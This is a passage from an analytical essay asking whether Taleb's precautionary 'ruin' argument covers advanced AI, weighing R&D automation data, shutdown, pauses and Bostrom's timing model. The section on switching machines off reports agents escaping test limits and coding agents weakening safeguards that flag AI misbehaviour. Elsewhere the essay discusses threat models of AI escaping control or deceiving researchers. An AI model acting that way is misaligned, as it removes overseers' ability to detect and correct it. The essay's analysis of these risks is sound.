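A research project also consists of many tasks. If an agent has a 46% chance of finishing each task and the chances are independent, it will finish five in a row only 2% of the time. At 79% per task it would finish all five 31% of the time, and at about 87% it would do so half the time. In practice a researcher steps in when an agent gets stuck, so agents can be very useful long before they can work alone.

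Anthropic uses a different measure, the share of its research and development that its model Claude leads. It counts Claude as leading when Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. That share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind these figures, so they are not fully independent of it.

A simple calculation shows why the work that people still do matters so much. Suppose AI does a share *a* of the work in no time at all, while people do the rest at their old pace. Research then speeds up by a factor of

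1 / (1 − *a*).

The factor is only 1.35 at 26%, but it is 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%. The explosive growth that safety writers fear therefore depends largely on automating the last part of the work, unless AI also makes people much faster at the tasks they keep. If that last part is mostly judgement, METR's finding about useless evaluations is more reassuring than it first looks.

METR also tried to measure the overall effect at Anthropic. Anthropic's models had been improving on clearly defined tasks at about 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, but it had no controlled experiment to prove this. Outsiders cannot properly check the judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence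 METR had found most informative, and that much of it allowed several interpretations.

The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who expects AI to end badly, took the assessment as confirmation. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI means recursive self-improvement), he stressed that METR had observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

Anthropic's acceleration may have come from reinforcement learning rather than from coding agents. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed, but in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents then, because they were not good enough. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025. Since each company sped up once, Anthropic may have got the same benefit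 from reinforcement learning a year later. This is a serious objection, because a gain from one new training method need not lead to further gains, whereas a gain from AI doing research might.

#### What the pretraining data add

A second line of evidence comes from OpenAI's base models, meaning its models after pretraining and before reinforcement learning. In November Pachocki published a record of how well they predict text they have not seen. The measure is log-perplexity, also called loss. For a text of *N* words,

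*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ log P(word | all earlier words),

and perplexity is e^*L*. (In practice the units are often pieces of words.) A model with a perplexity of four is as uncertain, on average, as someone guessing among four equally likely words, so lower is better.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR researchers Cotra and Denain (2026) and a colleague fit a trend to these data, which cover 13 models tested on code from OpenAI's codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

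The acceleration could have causes other than AI research by AI. *gw's Shortform* (2026), by the LessWrong forum user gw, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once and use the computing power that had built up. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out. He notes that OpenAI admits to having little test data (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026).

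Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar loss scores, although reinforcement learning made OpenAI's models far more capable in the almost three years between their releases. Two indexes that combine many tests of finished models do not show the break that appears in the loss data. To explain this gap, METR's researchers hypothesized on 5 December that models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish article written by AI under a human editor. The loss data are therefore good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining has improved quickly, but much weaker evidence about who or what improved it.

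#### Forecasts of full automation

Some forecasters extrapolate from these measurements. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, did so with Anthropic's figures for the share of its research that Claude leads. If that trend continued, Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, and AI could plausibly be doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but adds that the estimates could be wrong, bottlenecks could appear, or the companies could choose to stop.

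These forecasts rest on the same Anthropic data as the measurements above, so the two are not independent. The share has risen from under 1% to 26%, but it may not keep rising at that pace, especially if the remaining work depends on judgement. Other forecasters have expected slower progress. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR used a simple model, which METR lists among its *Notes*, to forecast 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032. Most of the year's evidence came later, so new information may explain part of the gap.

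A forecast would not persuade Taleb, because he thinks single-number predictions are useless for processes that can reach extreme values. But his objection applies just as much to a confident prediction that automation is decades away.

No company has shown full automation of AI research, so Taleb could still say he is waiting to see it. The evidence has nonetheless weakened his premise. He could treat self-improving AI as speculation in 2024, but by late 2026 AI was doing a measurable and fast-growing part of AI research. It was still unclear how far this would go and how much it was already contributing to progress.

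### Robots

Taleb's premise about robots is still largely true. AI companies now build models to control robots, but a robot working in an unfamiliar building encounters far more unexpected situations than a program that writes code.

Walker expected robotics to become much easier once AI could automate AI research and improve itself. If he is right, the clumsiness of robots is reassuring only until then, so how reassuring it is depends on the previous premise.

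Most safety writers don't think a catastrophe would require robots. People already do physical work for someone they know only online, either for pay or because that person has deceived them, and a capable AI system could use them in the same way. It could also act through machines that are already connected to networks, or help someone make a pathogen, which would then spread on its own.

Taleb has a reasonable answer to part of this. An AI system with the goal of outliving humanity would have to keep power stations, data centres and chip factories working, which takes a great deal of physical labour, so it would have a reason to wait until robots could do that work. The clumsiness of robots is relevant to a planned takeover, but it offers no protection against a system that misjudges its own needs, or against a person who uses AI to start an epidemic.

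### Switching machines off

Taleb's fourth premise is true of a single machine, since shutting down a laptop stops whatever it was doing. Safety writers object that an advanced system would run in many places at once, and that people might depend on it too much to turn it off.

An AI system is harder to shut down when there are many copies of it, partly because every copy has to be stopped. Suppose 100 organisations run the same system and each has a 99% chance of shutting it down when told to. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all of them shut it down is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Some developers also publish models for anyone to download, and nobody can recall those copies. A few surviving copies of an ordinary program do no harm, since they go on doing what they did before, but surviving copies of an AI system would matter if one of them could restore the copies that had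 been shut down.

Dependence is a problem because whoever switches an AI off has to give up its help. OpenAI's report already shows a small sign of this. The company asked 101 people what they would give up for three months of access to its best agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. The question was hypothetical, and the respondents are hardly typical because they build AI for a living, but they are also the people who would have to switch the agents off if something went wrong in the laboratory. A hospital or power grid that relied on AI to the same degree would face a harder choice, because stopping the system could kill people.

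In tests, AI agents have sometimes broken out of the limits their developers set, and EconoTimes reported in November 2026 that California had sued OpenAI over at least 80 such escapes. OpenAI also disclosed in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI. Taleb left out the condition that people must know something is wrong before they will switch a system off, and an agent that weakens such safeguards makes them less likely to know.

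Escaping a test environment is different from escaping human control. After a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI added monitoring and restricted its systems' internet access, which it could do because it still controlled the machines. No one has observed an AI system spreading beyond human control or surviving a determined effort to shut it down.

This premise therefore still describes present AI accurately. It now gives less assurance about future AI, because developers have had trouble keeping agents within their limits and people increasingly rely on those agents. Taleb's wider claim, that AI is nowhere near living independently like a colony of humans, also holds, since nobody has shown a system that can maintain its own hardware and power supply without people.

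### If both sides agreed on the facts

Taleb told Walker that he would accept constraints on AI that could automate AI research, which is some evidence that the dispute is about what AI can do. If a company demonstrated AI that fully automated this research, he and the safety writers would probably agree that somebody should restrain it, although they might disagree about how.

Rupert Read's position is hard to explain this way. He helped write the ruin argument and shares Taleb's doubt about superintelligence, yet he wants precaution because he thinks unintelligent AI could do ruinous damage. Read and Taleb may still disagree about facts, but those facts would concern weapons, markets and laboratories, so better measurements of AI research would not settle the disagreement.

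People who largely agree about what AI can do still disagree about what to do next. Pachocki has access to OpenAI's internal results and worries about where they lead. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September he called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to make safety rules compulsory. As Kaplan summarises it, Pachocki later proposed that companies agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and that each company promise not to cross a limit until it is good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan agrees that people must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and he welcomes shared measures, but he thinks loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Both men work for companies that are still building more capable systems. Pause campaigners accept much the same account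 of the technology but want those companies to stop.

The limits that Pachocki and Kaplan discuss are closer to Taleb's answer to Walker than to a halt. Development continues while someone watches for a warning sign, and the constraints take effect when it appears. But Pachocki wants companies to agree on the constraints beforehand, while Taleb said that nobody can put constraints on research ahead of time. Two people could disagree about this timing even if they agreed about what AI can do.

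How much this matters depends on how quickly AI could go from doing part of the research to doing all of it. If the change took ten years, Taleb could wait for a demonstration and there would still be time to act. If it took a few months, the demonstration might come too late. Nobody knows in advance how long it would take, so even if Taleb and the campaigners agreed about what AI can do today, they could not use today's evidence to settle whether people should act on a suspected danger or wait until someone has shown that it is real.

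## Whether the ruin argument as written covers AI

The 2014 paper's rule is to act on a suspected danger without waiting for someone to show that it is real. If that rule covers advanced AI, pause campaigners can rely on it even though Taleb won't join them. If it doesn't, they are misapplying his framework, which would explain his refusal. The paper discusses nuclear energy and modified crops but not AI, so testing this explanation means asking what someone must believe about AI to conclude that it meets each of the paper's conditions.

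### The conditions

The rule applies only where people suspect a risk of severe harm to the public worldwide. Those who suspect such a risk from AI usually believe that companies could build superintelligence and that people could lose control of it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would not base policy on either belief. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with earlier inventions and argue that, if their view of AI is right, drastic measures against uncontrollable superintelligence would do more harm than good. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that AI will begin to improve itself, and that their arguments about what it cannot do will then no longer hold.

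The harm must also be able to spread through a whole system. Campaigners assume that a superintelligent system could copy itself across computer networks, but AI can also be systemic because many people use the same model. Taleb and colleagues illustrate the danger of monoculture with the nineteenth-century potato famine, when one disease could ruin a crop of nearly identical plants. They add that in nature a mutated organism does not immediately become a large fraction of its species. A new version of a popular AI model, however, can reach most of its users within days, giving them all the same flaws. In a 2015 blog post, the statistician Andrew Gelman accepted the paper's distinction between risks that strike everyone together, such as a global war, and risks that strike people separately, such as car crashes, though he was sceptical of other parts of the paper.

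These two kinds of spread call for different remedies. Variety helps against a shared flaw, because a fault in one of ten models harms fewer people than a fault in the only one. But variety increases the risk of a system that nobody can stop, because one such system is enough to cause ruin and ten developers mean ten chances of building it. The argument from monoculture therefore gives little support for a halt.

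Extinction meets the condition that the harm be irreversible, but losing control of AI need not end in extinction. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers it far from certain that everyone would die if somebody deployed a superintelligence with bad goals. The survivors might still have no way to remove it. The 2014 paper counts the complete destruction of "an irreplaceable aspect of a system" as ruin, and humanity's control over its own future could reasonably count as such an aspect, though the paper's examples are biological.

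Almost nobody disputes that AI meets the last condition, the lack of near-certainty that the action is safe. Reed (2026) interviewed Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, about the leading companies' broadly similar plans for controlling superintelligence. Irving thinks the plans could work, but nobody has a strong argument that they will. Years of fairly harmless chatbots do not add much evidence of safety. Taleb and colleagues answer a similar point about crops by saying that nobody calls a giant game of Russian roulette safe because the last player survived. The chatbots' record is also short and covers weaker systems. Critics object to requiring near-certainty. Gelman wrote that arguments from "scientific near-certainty" tend to resemble a one-sided bet, in which people count only one kind of error.

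The paper also associates ruin with "top-down" engineering and safety with "bottom-up" tinkering. AI does not fit neatly into either category, because engineers choose the training method but do not design the resulting abilities. Taleb and colleagues praise the internet, Wikipedia and iPhone apps for growing through small changes that people test in the real world. An AI company could say it works the same way, by releasing a model, finding its faults and fixing them. But the paper says this is safe only while failures stay local. Whether the ruin argument covers AI therefore depends on whether a failure could spread beyond repair, rather than on whether AI is top-down or bottom-up.

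### How much suspicion is enough

If any suspicion were enough to trigger the rule, it would forbid everything. The paper's answers to several objections of this kind show which dangers it exempts and why.

One objection is that nobody can prove the Loch Ness monster doesn't exist, so precaution would require people to behave as if it did. Taleb and colleagues reply that nobody is deciding whether to swim in the lake, and that even a real monster could harm only the people there. They don't rely on the monster being improbable. Another objection is that someone who follows the principle would never cross a road. They reply that pedestrians can look before they cross, and that one person's fatal mistake doesn't cause others to make it. They exempt both dangers because the harm is local.

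They answer a third objection differently. If small causes can have enormous effects, scratching one's nose might end life on Earth. This harm would be global, so they can't dismiss it as local, and they point instead to the Earth's record of surviving small disturbances. They exempt this danger because it is improbable, but they have a vast record to show that it is. One of Gelman's readers recalled a lawsuit that tried to stop the Large Hadron Collider from starting in case it made a black hole. The same reasoning applies there, because cosmic rays have been producing more violent collisions in the atmosphere for billions of years.

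Superintelligence qualifies for neither exemption, because its harm would not stay local if it escaped control, and nature has not already tested it trillions of times. Sounding far-fetched is not enough to exempt a danger either. The paper applies the rule to potential global harm whether the probabilities are "large or small", and treats whether global harm is possible at all as the essential question.

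But this reading makes the rule too easy to trigger. Anyone can invent a new and global danger, for instance by claiming that a particular arrangement of satellites will summon hostile aliens. That arrangement has no record of safety, and the harm would not be local. The paper excludes such inventions only through the word "genuine", which it does not define.

Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, describe this as a threshold problem. They were writing about an older version of the principle, but the problem carries over. If the principle requires only the slightest indication of harm, it covers every risky activity. If it requires good evidence, it no longer applies when the science is uncertain, which is when people need it.

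The law has some intermediate thresholds. Druzin and colleagues cite a trade dispute over asbestos in which the World Trade Organization's appeal body let states rely on a minority scientific opinion if it came from "qualified and respected" sources. Concern about AI would meet that standard, since they also cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. However, the ruling only permits states to act, while the 2014 rule forbids an action outright, so the 2014 rule should require at least as much scientific support.

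Relying on researchers also fits poorly with the paper, which mocks the idea that only biologists may judge the risks of modified crops. The paper says that to understand roulette, one asks a probabilist, not a carpenter. One of Gelman's readers replied that a carpenter can help check whether a real wheel is fair. The two positions can be reconciled if experts' warnings carry more weight than their reassurances. A researcher who describes a way for an AI system to escape control has shown that there is something to check, while failing to think of one does not show that none exists.

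I think the most workable threshold is a causal route that people can describe and examine. It would exclude the satellites, since nothing connects their arrangement to aliens. It would probably include superintelligence, because safety writers describe how a system could gain copies, resources and influence, even though they cannot say exactly what it would do. Taleb and colleagues come close to this standard when they recommend studying how a system is connected instead of predicting specific harms. But they do not state the standard, so anyone who uses it is adding to the text.

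### Training a model as research or release

Taleb exempted research in his interview with Walker, but the 2014 paper contains no such exemption and applies to any "action or policy". It criticizes the release of modified organisms into the wild without tests of their ecological effects, which implies that contained tests beforehand would be welcome. It also condemns "rapid headlong experimentation with global ruin", so calling something an experiment does not excuse it if the harm can get out.

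By that test, a training run is contained only if the machines have no outside connection and the resulting system can't influence the people who read its answers. Theft is also a problem, because a trained model is a file that a thief can copy, while someone who steals a modified seed still has to grow it.

Druzin and colleagues do not settle whether the line belongs at the design stage or at market release. They would keep AI products off the market until developers understand their potential harms, including any threat to human existence. Yet they also quote an official report on Europe's AI treaty that says people can address AI risks effectively "only" at the design stage, and a market rule would apply too late for that.

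Bostrom gives the best reason for not stopping development too early. He divides the time before launch into two phases: companies first develop the ability to build superintelligence, then pause before deploying it. He recommends moving quickly through the first phase and slowly through the second, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to advance fastest at the start of the pause, because researchers can then study the real system instead of guessing from weaker ones. Halting development before that system exists would forgo this research.

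Bostrom's models, however, assume that the catastrophe can happen only at launch. If the system could deceive the researchers studying it, or escape while they studied it, the pause would itself expose people to ruin. Bostrom concedes in a footnote that there may be no specific moment of launch, only a gradual series of deployments. He thinks his conclusions should still hold in that case. His conclusions about costs and benefits may hold, but regulators would have no obvious point at which to demand proof of safety.

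So the text supports restricting AI development once it exposes outsiders to harm that could spread, but not banning every experiment with AI. Someone who wants to stop training runs has to argue that developers cannot contain the resulting systems, and that argument is stronger for a system that might outwit its makers than for the systems companies have built so far.

### One decisive step or repeated exposure

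The survival formula applies to a risk that people take repeatedly, but much of the fear about superintelligence concerns a single step. On one common view, humanity will build it once, and the attempt will either go fatally wrong or produce a system that can prevent later disasters.

A campaigner who holds this view cannot use the paper's most sweeping statement, that people must treat any genuine risk of ruin as inevitable, because it comes from the argument about repetition. The campaigner can still use the claim that the loss is infinite, but that claim is more open to dispute.

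Whether superintelligence would be a single step or a repeated exposure to ruin depends partly on politics. Suppose ten developers each build such a system, and each attempt independently carries a 5% risk of ruin. If the first success leads the others to stop, people face one risk of 5%. If a race leads all ten to go ahead, the chance of ruin is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Even people who would accept one attempt therefore have a reason to support an agreement limiting the number of attempts.

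A successful first attempt might also leave a lasting danger. In his comparison with a perpetual safety machine, Yampolskiy assumes that people would have to keep a superintelligence under control for as long as it runs. If it had a one in a thousand chance of breaking free each year, the chance of it breaking free would be about 10% within a century and about 63% within a thousand years. The formula then still applies, but to the years of operation rather than the launch. Someone who expects control to improve with experience would answer that the yearly risk should fall, so the total could stay small.

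Häggström's warning about successive releases is the argument for a halt that best fits the formula. Nate Soares's claim that building superintelligence soon would kill everyone doesn't depend on the formula.

### Pascal's wager and invented dangers

The infinite loss gives the argument the same problem as Pascal's wager. If any possibility of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God, it is also reason to fear a god who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. Turner and Hartzell report that the philosopher Neil Manson raised this "many gods" objection to precaution against merely possible catastrophes. The precaution might also cause a catastrophe, so the argument gives as much reason to avoid the precaution as to take it.

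Someone could apply this directly to AI. Building superintelligence might kill everyone, but halting it might leave humanity helpless against a plague that superintelligence could have stopped.

The usual reply is that the dangers of AI are not remote enough for the comparison. James Franklin, in *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory*, contrasts philosophers, who can invent gods with strange motives, with safety engineers at nuclear plants, who have no time for such inventions. The engineers examine failures that the plant's design makes possible. AI safety writers can claim to do the same when they study how an AI system might escape its limits, though they have no finished system to inspect.

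This reply succeeds only by giving up part of the argument. Comparing how well supported the dangers are means weighing probabilities, which an infinite loss was supposed to make unnecessary. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that weighing them leads to implausible results whichever way it is done. Someone who always accepts slightly longer odds for a much larger payoff will end up betting on nearly impossible outcomes, while someone who stops at some point has to be implausibly averse to risk and will still sometimes favour strange long shots. This difficulty affects every theory of extreme stakes, not just the case against AI, but it does count against anyone who thinks the word "ruin" settles the matter without an estimate of how likely ruin is.

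### Ruin on both sides

Manson's objection becomes serious when precaution itself carries a real danger. In *Precautions & nature*, Cass Sunstein calls strong versions of the precautionary principle incoherent, because regulation also creates risks, so the principle bans the regulation it requires. Alan Forrester makes a related point about Taleb's version in *Criticising Taleb's Precautionary Principle Paper* (2019). Drawing on the physicist David Deutsch, he argues that existing knowledge may contain errors that could destroy civilisation, so people need new knowledge to survive. Both objections apply to AI because it might help prevent pandemics or wars.

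Taleb and colleagues faced this objection when supporters of genetically modified crops warned of famine. They called the warning deceitful and compared it to urging poor people to play Russian roulette for money. They also gave two better answers. The first is that hunger has simpler remedies. The corn that the United States was turning into fuel, more than 40% of its crop, was enough to feed two-thirds of a billion people. The second is that a technical remedy can do more damage than the problem. They listed medical treatments whose dangers testing had missed, such as thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects.

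Neither answer shows that a simpler remedy always exists. To see why this matters, suppose that superintelligence would bring a 10% risk of ruin if built today, and that safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk from superintelligence each year. Suppose also that everything else brings a 0.2% risk of ruin each year, and that a successful superintelligence would end that risk. These invented figures illustrate the trade-off between building superintelligence sooner and waiting.

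| When people build it | Chance of ruin while waiting | Risk from AI at launch | Total chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| After 16 years | 3% | 1.9% | 5% |
| After 66 years | 12% | 0.01% | 12% |
| Never | Rises towards 100% | None | Rises towards 100% |

The best date to build AI is when another year of research would reduce the risk from AI by only about as much as another year of waiting adds. Waiting until the risk from AI falls to one in ten thousand, which might count as near-certainty that it is safe, is worse than building it at once. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) makes the same kind of comparison. Binder was surprised by how easily risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

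The paper's answer about simpler remedies is still persuasive. If better vaccines and diplomacy halved the other risks to 0.1% a year, waiting 66 years would carry a total risk of about 6%, which is less than the risk of building at once. A campaigner who wants a very long halt therefore has a strong reason to reduce other dangers by ordinary means. An opponent who cites those dangers has to show that superintelligence is needed to deal with them. Because both building and waiting could end in ruin, the ruin argument alone no longer favours either, and people have to compare probabilities.

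### The cost of delay in lives

Bostrom's main objection concerns ordinary deaths. Where Hunt and Yampolskiy see Russian roulette, he sees risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, since about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure ageing and disease. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that they would have 1,400 if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it lengthens the average remaining life when

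(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33%.

When delay makes AI safer, the limit is lower. Let *m*₀ be the present yearly death rate, *m*₁ the rate after success and *r* the rate at which research reduces the risk. Rearranging the formula in Bostrom's simplest model of timing, the best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

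(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

With his death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400, and research removing a tenth of the risk each year, this is about 19%. In the example above, the risk from AI starts at 10%, so launching at once is best under Bostrom's model, whereas waiting 16 years was best for the survival of civilisation. Under his more elaborate models, which allow for impatience and dislike of risk, a pause of months or a few years is often best.

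The two answers differ because Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. Taleb and colleagues had in effect rejected that approach in their reply about crossing the road. They wrote that every individual life ends, and that treating the risks people take with their own lives like a risk to civilisation is "an inappropriate ego trip". In their sense, 170,000 deaths a day are not ruin, because humanity continues. They measure ruin by the future that would cease to exist, and Bostrom's calculation leaves out most of that future.

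He acknowledges this in an introductory note to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he says that he set aside the question of how to minimise the risk to humanity's survival. In the discussion of the post, he added that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct approach. He also grants that anti-ageing treatments developed without superintelligence could justify a much longer wait, perhaps 50 years.

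His objection nevertheless shows that following the ruin argument would mean people who are old or ill now lose a chance of a cure so that later generations can be safer. Many people would think that fair, but this is a moral judgement about future generations that can't be derived from a theorem about survival.

### The risks of a halt

A halt looks like the kind of remedy the paper prefers, since companies would only have to stop doing something. But enforcing one worldwide would require a lot of new regulation, perhaps including inspections of data centres and controls on chips and research.

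Bostrom lists many ways for a pause to go wrong. Development might move to secret military projects or to the least cooperative countries. Chips and methods might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances in a dangerous leap when it ends. The enforcement system might turn into a worldwide tyranny, which could be systemic and hard to reverse. He thinks it is less risky for a leading company to use up some of its head start by pausing, because this needs no enforcement system and ends when a rival catches up. That limit also means the pause would probably be short.

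Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that a halt would last. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they point out that nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get, while the main techniques for building AI are widely known. They think rivals can match the leading models within months. They would rather make society more resilient, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals defend their computers. They argue that a single breakthrough in cheap training could defeat a system of restrictions, and that the damage would be greater if nobody had prepared.

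Resilience is close to the paper's advice to put up barriers that stop shocks from spreading. It works against people who misuse AI, because they still have to get materials and break into systems. It offers less protection against a superintelligence that could look for gaps in every defence at once, and campaigners who fear that will think it inadequate. They could also answer that most of Bostrom's list describes badly designed pauses. But the paper's standard applies to their remedy too, so a global enforcement system would also have to be examined for harm that could spread and become permanent.

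### Which uses the text supports

Only a small part of the conflict comes from misapplying the ruin argument. Anyone who believes that companies could build superintelligence and it could permanently escape control can call for a halt without misreading the 2014 paper. The proposal that matches the paper most closely is PauseAI's, which would require developers to show how to build such systems safely before they resume training.

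Campaigners often rely on claims that are not in the text. They say that the testimony of AI researchers makes a suspicion genuine, that losing control without dying counts as ruin, and that a training run counts as an exposure. Each is a sensible extension, but campaigners have to argue for it and cannot simply cite Taleb.

Other uses depart from the paper. Hunt and Yampolskiy demand more certainty than it does. Price's upper limit on risk and Häggström's willingness to accept some small chance of extinction are more permissive than the paper, which does not accept a genuine risk of ruin at any probability. Applying the survival formula to a single decisive step is also a departure. The largest departure would be to exempt a worldwide ban from the scrutiny its supporters demand for AI, because Taleb and his co-authors warned against remedies that bring their own systemic risks.

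## Whether Taleb is inconsistent

Taleb refuses to join the campaigners who call for a halt to superintelligence. If their call doesn't depend on misreading the 2014 paper, one possible explanation is that he is applying his own framework unevenly.

The charge that Taleb is inconsistent concerns the evidence he wants before he decides. For genetically modified crops, he puts the burden of proof on the developers and does not ask critics to demonstrate a route to ruin. For AI, he told Walker that he would wait and see whether it can automate AI research. If the same rule applies to both, AI developers should have to show now that their work is safe, and people who fear it should not have to demonstrate anything. He can still reach different conclusions about different technologies without being inconsistent. For example, he tolerates small nuclear reactors and condemns modified crops, and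 he gives a reason for treating them differently.

Taleb has explained why a lack of evidence of harm does not reassure him. In Ferriss's *Nassim Nicholas Taleb & Scott Patterson* (2023), he asked Ferriss whether he would drink a glass of water if told there was "no evidence that it's poisonous." Ferriss replied that the wording would spook him. Taleb said people defend genetically modified crops in the same way, and that he answers, "There's no evidence that they're not harmful." A campaigner could use the same words about self-improving AI.

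### Crops, the coronavirus and AI

Modified crops were already in wide use by 2014. Taleb and colleagues reported that these crops made up almost 90% of American corn and 94% of soybeans. They did not describe how a particular crop would cause a catastrophe. They warned that the crops could cross-breed with wild plants, and objected that regulators check only a few of the ways a new protein might do harm. They also wrote that the American food regulator relied on assurances from Monsanto and similar companies, whose executives had financial reasons to care more about the next quarter's profits than about long-term global effects.

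The coronavirus was much newer when Taleb spoke about it. Chatham House's *New Coronavirus Outbreak* (2020), dated 23 January, reported more than 500 confirmed cases in five countries. Three days later, Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb's *Systemic risk of pandemic via novel pathogens* (2020) called for limits on movement as soon as an outbreak starts, especially when people know little about the pathogen. Nobody yet knew, for instance, whether people without symptoms could pass the virus on.

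Norman and colleagues argued that the early figures were probably too low. Deaths lag behind infections, so the first death rates look low. Early estimates of how many people each patient infects are also likely to miss superspreaders. Suppose 5% of patients infect 40 people each and the rest infect nobody. The true average is two, but about 60% of ten-patient samples would contain no superspreaders and give an estimate of zero.

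Taleb and his co-authors thought humanity very likely to survive any single pandemic, including this one, but argued for early action because exposure is repeated. They wrote that failing to restrict movement would "eventually cost everything", if not in this outbreak then in a later one. Taleb was therefore willing to recommend costly restrictions against a threat he expected humanity to survive.

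| | Modified crops, 2014 | Coronavirus, January 2020 | AI, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of spread when he spoke | Farmers grew them widely, and they could breed with wild plants | More than 500 confirmed cases in five countries | Many people used chatbots, but nobody had shown AI multiplying by itself |
| Who must prove what | Developers must show near-certain safety | A virus has no developer, so governments must act without proof of how bad it is | People who fear AI must wait until it shows that it can automate AI research |
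| When to act | Before release | In the early stages | After the ability appears |
| What he would restrain | Release, but not research | Travel and contact between people | Nothing yet |

AI resembles genetically modified crops more than the virus on the burden of proof. Companies choose to build AI, profit from it and carry out many of the safety tests themselves, which is much of what Taleb and his co-authors held against Monsanto. But AI is the only one of the three risks where Taleb wants people to wait for the dangerous ability to appear before they act.

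### The best defence

The best defence of Taleb is that he consistently treats uncertainty about harm as a reason to restrain something only once it can clearly multiply, since until then there is nothing to restrain. Everybody knew that plants and viruses reproduce, and the uncertainty was about how much harm these particular ones would do. With AI, Taleb doubted that the multiplication would happen at all. His request that Walker let him know once AI starts multiplying fits this reading well.

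The 2014 paper advises studying how harm could spread instead of predicting what the harm would be. An analyst can study how far pollen travels or where aircraft fly, but in 2024 an analyst of self-improving AI would have been studying a process that did not yet exist.

The defence extends to research. In letting AI research continue, Taleb treats AI researchers as he treats geneticists, whose experiments he never opposed.

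However, reproduction cannot be the whole difference, because Taleb and his co-authors also feared that modified crops could harm people's health, and that fear did not depend on reproduction. Corn goes into so many processed foods, as syrup, oil and starch, that a harmful modification would reach nearly everyone. This kind of harm spreads because people use the same product, and by 2024 chatbots were spreading in that way too. Taleb could reply that people can stop using a chatbot, but this would not separate the two cases, because people can also stop eating a particular kind of corn.

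Taleb also did not wait for biologists to agree that modified crops could cause a catastrophe. *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* accepts his mathematics but calls his biology naive. Taleb considered the possibility of uncontrolled spread sufficient reason for precaution, even though it was disputed whether such spread could lead to ruin.

His exemption for research is hard to defend as a general rule. Gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new abilities for study, is dangerous because a laboratory might release something that multiplies. The United States imposed a moratorium on it in 2014 and lifted it in December 2017, according to Econlib, an economics website. Econlib calculates that even a one-in-three chance that Covid came from a laboratory would imply more than a million expected deaths from laboratory leaks in a single year. Georgetown Security Studies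 Review argues that the "mere possibility" of such a leak should be enough to inform decisions about this research.

A moratorium in one country shows that a government can restrain research before it has proof of disaster, even though it does not stop scientists elsewhere. Neither Taleb nor Walker raised this example when they discussed AI. If Taleb supports such limits, he needs to explain why AI research is different. Opposing them would make him consistent about research, but he would be accepting a risk of the kind of pandemic he fears most.

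### How long the warning would last

Taleb's advice on pandemics is to act before the facts are known. "If you must panic, panic early," he told Ferriss. The other guest, the journalist Scott Patterson, recalled that health authorities had in effect told people in early 2020 to "sit tight and assess", and said that anyone who did so would be too late. Taleb agreed. Yet waiting to see whether AI can automate AI research also means putting off action until the facts are known.

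Whether it is a mistake depends on two lengths of time. Let *W* be the time from the first clear evidence of danger to irreversible harm, and let *R* be the time people need to impose constraints that work. Waiting for clear evidence is safe only if

*W* > *R*.

Suppose an outbreak starts with 100 infections, the number doubles every three days, and the government needs 30 days to respond. The number doubles ten times in those 30 days, so the government faces 100 × 2¹⁰, or about 102,000, infections. If it responded in 15 days, it would face 3,200.

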